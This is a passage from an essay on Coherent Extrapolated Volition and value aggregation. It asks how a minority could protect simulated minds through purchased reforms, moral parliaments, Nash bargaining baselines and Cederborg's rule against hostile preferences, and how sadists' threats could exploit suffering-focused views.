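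Ord observes that people rarely make trades based on moral differences and have almost no institutions for doing so. Before the 2012 American presidential election, the website Repledge planned to match donations to the Republicans with donations to the Democrats and send both to charity. It closed before making any trades, presumably because of unresolved questions about election law. A majority could create similar obstacles for the five, for example by making it illegal for people to sell limits on how they use their own share.

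### Should the protectors have to pay?

If none of these obstacles arises and the five pay 3 units for the reform, the ninety-five end up with more than they would have had if nobody had objected to their entertainment. The payment looks rather like a ransom that the kidnappers get to keep. If only fifty of the ninety-five ran simulated worlds, those fifty would receive all of it, and the forty-five with harmless hobbies would get nothing.

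On Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that people who want to protect others should use their own influence to do it. He imagines an animal lover who wants the programmers to guarantee animals' safety from the start, so that her extrapolated volition doesn't have to use any of its voting strength to protect them. He replies that other people may not consider this just, and that the programmers have no particular reason to listen to her rather than to someone who disagrees. The programmers, he says, want to be fair and to prevent a fight over who rules the world.

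His position makes sense because any group can claim to be protecting victims, as with vetoes. If wishes on behalf of victims didn't use up any of a group's share, every group would have an incentive to make that claim. Deducting them from the share lets the machine treat all these groups alike without deciding whose victims are real.

But the defence treats the victims' safety as something the protector wants for herself. In the case of the selfish 90%, Yudkowsky held that the victims are owed fairness too. If that is right, the five are being asked to give up resources for something the victims are already owed. The case for requiring this is strongest when people have real doubts about whether the victims can suffer, and weakest when the victims have minds just like human ones.

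The worked example also shows that the victims bear the risk. If the ninety-five had to supply the resources for the reform, their output would be 93.1 instead of 95, and suffering would be 9.5. Suffering is almost the same when the five supply them, so the victims have little reason to care which group does. With a minority of 1%, however, suffering would be 9.9 if the majority supplied the resources but 55 if the minority had to. The victims would endure the additional 45 units because the minority would have too few resources for the whole reform.

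How much the protectors can do depends on how the designers set the shares. The commenter on Arbital who thought equal votes were an odd way to avoid conflict suggested giving each person just enough influence that they have no reason to defect. The commenter also imagined becoming dictator of the world and not wanting to be a jerk about it. The designers could divide all resources equally among living people or leave everyone with what they have, but people could justifiably object to either.

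The usual reply is that a superintelligence will create so much wealth that nobody needs to fight over shares. The commenter accepted this for people who want happy, normal lives, but not for people with wishes about the world as a whole, because acting on any such wish takes resources that somebody else could use. The five belong to this second group, so the size of their share matters a lot. If people kept their present wealth and the five owned 1% of it, the five could buy half of the reform. If they owned 10%, they could afford a reform that cost five times as much.

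## Would a negotiated compromise protect the minority?

The five can buy a reform from the ninety-five only after somebody has divided up the resources. People could instead negotiate over the whole future, using votes in place of money. Yudkowsky had such a procedure in mind when he wrote on Arbital that a small group with a strong preference should be able to protect animals. In a moral parliament, delegates representing different views or people bargain and vote, with influence proportional to their numbers or weight.

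### A parliament that expects a lottery

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord designed the moral parliament for one person who isn't sure which moral theory is right. She imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be right. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide. Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 and sketched it informally in 2009. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives a fuller account.

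In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She gives a 40% probability to a theory on which only human welfare matters, 30% to one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a simple rule against eating pork. The theory she finds most likely recommends the pie, because she would enjoy it most. The linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry. Few delegates rank it first, but none strongly objects to it, and the ten delegates who care about clams strongly object to the linguine.

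The clams are in much the same position as the simulated people, since nine in ten delegates see nothing wrong with harming clams. Under ordinary voting, a bloc with more than half the votes could ignore the other delegates. Newberry and Ord therefore consider a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a group with 1% of the votes then has a 1% chance of deciding the outcome, so the other delegates have a reason to bargain with it and find an option it can accept.

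A real lottery would occasionally choose something that almost everyone opposes. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain and vote in the belief that a lottery will follow, but then adopt the option with the most votes. They admit that members of a real parliament would eventually realize that there is no lottery. Kira's delegates are imaginary, so she can suppose that they never find out.

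This supposition is more awkward in CEV, where the delegates represent real people. Extrapolation is supposed to give those people more knowledge, yet the delegates have to be wrong about how the machine counts their votes. The five benefit from this mistake, because if the delegates of the ninety-five knew the truth, they could keep the simulated worlds without conceding anything. A majority that learned how the procedure had worked might feel cheated and want to replace it.

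### Saving influence for one issue

A parliament helps the five most when it decides several questions together. Suppose the hundred delegates must decide whether to keep the simulated worlds and whether to settle a large region of space. The ninety-five each give 90 points to settling the region and 10 to keeping the worlds, while the five each give 90 to closing the worlds and 10 to leaving the region empty.

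If all the delegates voted for what they liked best, the majority would have a 95% chance of getting everything it wanted and the minority a 5% chance. Those chances are worth an average of 95 points to each of the ninety-five and 5 to each of the five. They could instead agree to settle the region and close some of the worlds. The ninety-five would gain from any deal that closed fewer than half of the worlds, and the five from any deal that closed more than about 6%. If the worlds were worth less than 5 points to the majority, it would agree to close them all.

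In exchange, the five give up their small chance of keeping the region empty. Newberry and Ord describe delegates as using their "negotiating capital" on the decisions that matter most to them. Adding up everyone's points would be worse for the five, because the ninety-five's total of 950 for keeping the worlds exceeds the five's 450 for closing them.

These deals are impossible if the parliament takes one question at a time. The five would then have nothing to offer in return for votes against the simulated worlds, because the settlement of space would be decided in a different session. Newberry and Ord point out that separate decisions can lead to a combination that is worse than some other combination according to every theory. Separate votes can also produce a cycle. If a third of the delegates rank three options *a*, *b*, *c*, another third rank them *b*, *c*, *a*, and the rest rank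 them *c*, *a*, *b*, then two thirds prefer *a* to *b*, two thirds prefer *b* to *c*, and two thirds prefer *c* to *a*.

A single vote on everything would solve both problems. Newberry and Ord think it would be far too complicated for a human to follow, though a superintelligence might manage it. The five would want such a vote so that they could trade. But it would cover every possible future, including ones with vast torture, and people may start bargaining over those.

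### What happens if nobody agrees

Any deal that closes between about 6% and 50% of the simulated worlds would be better for everyone than the expected lottery, so the delegates still need to choose one. The standard answer in economics is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply a version of it in which the parties have unequal weights. It selects the outcome with the largest value of

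(u1 − d1)^p1 × (u2 − d2)^p2 × ... × (un − dn)^pn.

Here u1 is how good the outcome is for party 1, d1 is how good things would be for that party without an agreement, and p1 is the party's weight. Because the formula multiplies the parties' gains, doubling all of one party's u and d values doesn't change which outcome wins. The machine therefore doesn't need the normalisation that adding up wishes would require.

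It needs the d's, which make up the bargaining baseline, meaning what each party assumes will happen if no agreement is reached. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this baseline crucial because nobody will accept a deal that leaves them worse off than the baseline, and because a party with little to gain from an agreement is in a strong bargaining position. For moral theories in one person's head, there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. The paper lists some natural candidates for the baseline, including the worst available outcome for each party, a lottery in which one party gets its favourite option, and doing nothing.

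The choice among them matters a lot to the five. The next table applies the formula to the invented example, with weights of 0.95 for the majority and 0.05 for the minority. It assumes nobody can settle the region of space without the machine's help.

| Bargaining baseline | Simulated worlds that close | Region of space |
|---|---|---|
| A lottery between the two sides' favourite futures | 8% | Settled |
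| The worst outcome for each side | 50% | Settled |
| The machine does nothing, and the worlds run without it | 56% | Settled |
| The machine does nothing, and the worlds can't run without it | 100% | Empty |

With the lottery as the baseline, the ninety-five already expect 95 points out of 100, so they have little to gain from a deal and would concede little. In the last row, the machine does nothing unless there is a deal. The five already get everything they want from that, so no agreement can offer them more, and they could block the settlement of space forever.

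If the simulated worlds were the only question, the five would do much worse. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that when two parties have only two options and the baseline is each party's worst outcome, the Nash solution gives the same odds as the lottery, so the five would have a 5% chance of closing the worlds. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one way of adding up moral theories' verdicts, although they call the comparison "not completely clear-cut".

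### People who want others to suffer

The ninety-five are indifferent to suffering, but some people might want it, and the lottery would give them a surprising amount of power. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, imagines a tiny group of fanatics who think everyone else is a heretic. They believe that heretics deserve to suffer as much as possible, and they aren't bluffing to get something else.

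Both the fanatics' and the heretics' delegates believe that a lottery decides the outcome, and that even a few votes for the worst punishment give it some chance of happening. The fanatics' delegates will vote for it unless the others offer them something better, such as a milder punishment that is certain. The heretics' delegates will agree to vote for the milder punishment if they think a small chance of the worst one is worse. The milder punishment then gets most of the votes, and the machine carries it out. But there is no lottery, and the heretics could easily have outvoted the fanatics.

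An outcome can be milder than the alternative and still be terrible. In Cederborg's illustration, the machine creates 10^15 new minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments each mind for 10^15 subjective years. The heretics would accept even this if the machine could come up with something far worse, and Cederborg considers it very safe to assume that it could.

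One later reviewer thought such huge numbers distracted from the problem, which also arises with five people, two goods (cake and spanking) and a single sadist. The same reviewer did not expect a real superintelligence to have values as neat and easy to analyse as those in the thought experiment. That is a fair doubt about predicting what a machine would do, but a weaker defence of the parliament as an ideal, because Cederborg assumes that the machine represents everyone perfectly and works exactly as its designers intended.

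The objection depends on the fanatics being willing to make a deal. If their preferences were the exact reverse of everybody else's, no deal could be better for both sides. The delegates would vote for their favourites, and the heretics would win. But the fanatics only need to prefer a sure punishment to a small chance of a greater one, which doesn't seem hard to imagine.

### Yudkowsky's arithmetic

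In a note that he added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the objection and gave a simpler version. Suppose that 1% of people would sincerely like to create a hell for everyone but themselves. Let heaven be worth 1 to each of the others and an empty future 0, and let this hell be 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the baseline is a lottery over who becomes dictator, and the other 99% would all choose heaven, it is worth

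0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

to each of the 99%. That is slightly worse than nothing, so they would agree to a future worth nothing at all to them. The 1% could take everything in exchange for not creating hell.

The number 100 reflects Yudkowsky's thinking about what resources can produce, and need not mean that people give special weight to suffering. If the energy that makes one unit of happiness could instead make 100 units of misery, even a classical utilitarian would count the resulting hell as 100 times as bad as the heaven would be good.

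Someone with suffering-focused values will consider the lottery even worse. For a person who weights hell at 10,000, it is worth 0.99 − 100 = −99.01. She would accept a future 99 times as bad as heaven is good to avoid the lottery. The last column of the following table shows what this could mean in practice, assuming that a hell for a hundredth as many people is a hundredth as bad.

| How many times as bad hell is as heaven is good | Value of the lottery | Share of hell the person would accept for certain, with no heaven for anyone |
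|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | None |
| 100 | −0.01 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | 0.90% |
| 10,000 | −99.01 | 0.99% |

The people who care most about suffering can therefore be made to concede the most. Someone who believes that nothing makes up for torture would accept any outcome with less than 1% of the suffering in the full hell, even if nobody was ever happy again. In a population of 8 billion, that could mean almost 80 million people in torment.

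If most people had a weight of 10, they would refuse to give up heaven, and the sadists would not get the whole future. The sadists could still get a great deal from the five. To reduce the chance of hell, the five's delegates would offer the sadists the votes they had been saving for the simulated worlds. The ninety-five might notice how frightened the five were and leave them to make all the concessions. With a weight of 10, each of the ninety-five would give up at most 0.11 of heaven's value to escape the lottery, whereas the five would give up all of it and more.

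Newberry and Ord count it as an advantage of the parliament that a theory can't gain influence just by rating everything as enormously important. That remains true here, but a theory can still lose influence because it rates one outcome as enormously bad. When a machine adds up wishes, a strong fear counts in favour of the person who has it, up to whatever limit the normalisation sets, whereas in a negotiation other people can exploit that fear.

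Yudkowsky agreed with Cederborg that this was more than enough reason to reject a baseline in which a random person becomes dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was "not reliably smart enough to implement CEV". He also thought unenhanced humans probably shouldn't attempt CEV, even with a long time to think about it. His concession applies only to the baseline, and he did not choose a replacement.

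### Other baselines

The simplest change is to let the delegates know that the most popular option will win. A handful of fanatics would lose all their power, since nobody would fear their votes. But Cederborg points out that any united majority, however narrow, could then do anything it wanted to everyone else. The five would lose the vote on the simulated worlds and have nothing to bargain with.

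Using each side's worst outcome as the baseline looks much better for the five in the earlier table, but it doesn't solve Yudkowsky's problem. Suppose the only options are heaven, hell and lotteries between them, and that 1% of people are sadists who want hell. The Nash solution is then a 99% chance of heaven and a 1% chance of hell, by a result that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove. That lottery is again worth −0.01 to everyone else. This happens because the formula multiplies gains, so an outcome that leaves the sadists with no gain scores zero.

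This baseline also makes smaller problems seem trivial. Suppose a member of the five measures every deal against a hell worth −10,000. A deal that keeps the simulated worlds and is worth −10 then counts as a gain of 9,990, and closing the worlds would raise the gain to 10,000, only about 0.1% more. Adding a future of vast torture to the list had the same effect on the five under range normalisation.

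Designers could instead set the baseline at what would happen if the machine did nothing. Nobody would then face a lottery that could send them to hell. The baseline for CEV would also be a matter of fact, though it might be hard to predict, whereas a negotiation between theories in one person's head has no such baseline. But a sincere sadist is worse off when other people go to heaven. If every deal has to leave him at least as well off as the baseline, he can block heaven until the others compensate him. The designers could exclude him from the negotiation, but then they would have to decide whose wishes are bad enough to exclude.

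Doing nothing also leaves existing victims suffering. People who want to help sick wild animals therefore need an agreement with people who are content with the world as it is and can wait.

The timing of the negotiation could decide its result. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in their essay for Forethought, note that bargains depend heavily on how much power each party has and on what happens without an agreement, both of which can change over time. Before anyone has built the simulated worlds, the five may be able to prevent them by refusing to agree. Once the worlds are running on private computers, a failure to agree leaves them running. The five therefore have a reason to negotiate early, while the ninety-five have a reason to build first and negotiate afterwards.

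Another possible baseline gives each person a proportional share of resources and forbids people to use it against one another, so the sadists could no longer threaten their neighbours. But if the rules don't cover newly created minds, the sadists could fill their 1% share with tormented ones. A member of the five who considers that torment 100 times as bad as the best use of the same resources would be good would again value the outcome at 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. The sadists could therefore put pressure only on people who care about created minds.

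### A say over wishes about oneself

Cederborg thinks the deeper fault is that the machine acts on other people's wishes about a person, whom he calls Steve, without giving Steve any real influence over whether it should. Billions of other people determine which wishes about Steve the machine adopts, and Steve's vote hardly matters. The 2023 post argues that every AI designed to do what a group wants has this fault, however its designers define "group" or "wants".

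His remedy is a rule that the machine takes a preference about Steve into account only if either the preference counts as concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the machine doing so. The same rule applies to preferences about everyone whose wishes the machine consults. The fanatics' wish to see heretics tormented meets neither condition, so their delegates can't vote for it, and the heretics have no reason to offer a milder punishment.

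The rule leaves Steve's neighbours free to want him to be healthy, and it doesn't single out any group for special treatment. Somebody must define what counts as concern. A parent who wants to save Steve's soul by making him miserable for a year is concerned about him in one sense, and the rule does not require Steve's approval in that case. Cederborg describes many possible rules with different definitions, and argues that nearly any ordinary reading of the words would stop the fanatics.

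For the five, the most serious gap is that the rule, as Cederborg states it, protects only the individuals whose wishes the machine consults, which in CEV means the extrapolation base. The 10^15 minds in his thought experiment are not in the base. The rule protects them only indirectly, because the fanatics want to torment them in order to hurt a heretic, and that is a wish about the heretic. A sadist who wanted to create and torment minds for his own enjoyment would have no wish about any living human, so the machine would still take his preference into account. In a parliament, he could use that preference to extract concessions from anyone who cared about those minds.

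Extending the rule to every mind that anyone creates would stop the sadist, but it might not stop the ninety-five, who have no ill will toward the characters. Under the rule, a machine removes hostile wishes without checking what the remaining wishes cause. To protect the simulated people, the rule would have to forbid certain results as well as filter wishes. That would resemble the built-in right against torture that Yudkowsky refused to let the programmers add.

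The rule might even keep the machine from acting on the five's wish that the ninety-five stop running the simulated worlds, since the ninety-five would not approve. The machine must ignore the wish if it is about the ninety-five, but the rule doesn't restrict wishes about the simulated people, because they are outside the base. Most people would probably say the wish is about the simulated people, but the ninety-five could reply that it is about what they may do with their own computers. The designers would have to settle the question in advance.

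In January 2025, Cederborg argued that his objection also applies to AIs that add up everyone's normalised preferences, since these give equal influence to people who want others to suffer. In an invented example where everyone's preferences are scaled from 0 to 1, one such person could outweigh ninety-nine others without any negotiation.

| Option | Value to the sadist | Value to each of the other ninety-nine | Total |
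|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven for everyone | 0 | 1 | 99 |
| A severe punishment for the others | 0.5 | 0.999 | 99.401 |
| The worst hell the machine can devise | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The punishment wins because it takes up only a thousandth of each victim's scale, while the sadist gets half of the greatest satisfaction he can imagine. The punishment might be dreadful by any ordinary standard, but the worst hell is so much worse that it barely registers on the victims' scales. Under Cederborg's rule, the machine would drop the sadist's preference and choose heaven. If the victims were newly created minds, they would have no scales in the sum, and the sadist would need to outweigh only the people who cared about them.

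### Threats and sincere wishes

Cederborg's fanatics are sincere, but someone who doesn't care whether others suffer could still threaten to hurt them for gain. For example, Alice might threaten to mistreat animals because Bob cares about them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think even a small risk that people carry out such threats could remove most of the value from a future where many groups bargain. If 1% of all resources were used to carry out threats, and did 100 times as much harm as they could have done good, the harm would cancel all the good from the other 99%.

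Their essay finds that views are especially vulnerable to threats if they give bad things heavy weight, or if they count good and bad separately and don't let enough of one make up for the other. If people regularly carry out threats, those who hold such views are unlikely to be satisfied with the future, however much the bargainers gain from their other deals. Suffering-focused views usually have at least one of these features.

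As with trade, the minority could lose nearly everything it has to threats that nobody carries out. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with good values may be less willing to threaten others in return. They conclude that society should try hard to prevent threats that destroy value, even if this requires considerable sacrifices. The five and the ninety-five could both gain from an agreement to prevent such threats, although the five have more at stake and might again make most of the concessions.

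A machine that extrapolates people's wishes could ignore Alice's threat because she has no real interest in mistreating animals, but it could not ignore a fanatic for the same reason, since he would want the heretics to suffer even if they had nothing to offer him.

But people may be able to turn a threat into a sincere wish. If technology lets people change their own natures, Alice could make herself really want animals to suffer before the machine examines her, and her wish would then pass the test. The machine might instead look at what she wanted before she had any reason to change, or check whether her earlier self would have approved of the change for its own sake. Both tests need a rule for telling honest moral growth from a change made for advantage. A strict rule could also discount a member of the five who made herself more compassionate in the hope of strengthening the case for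 the victims.
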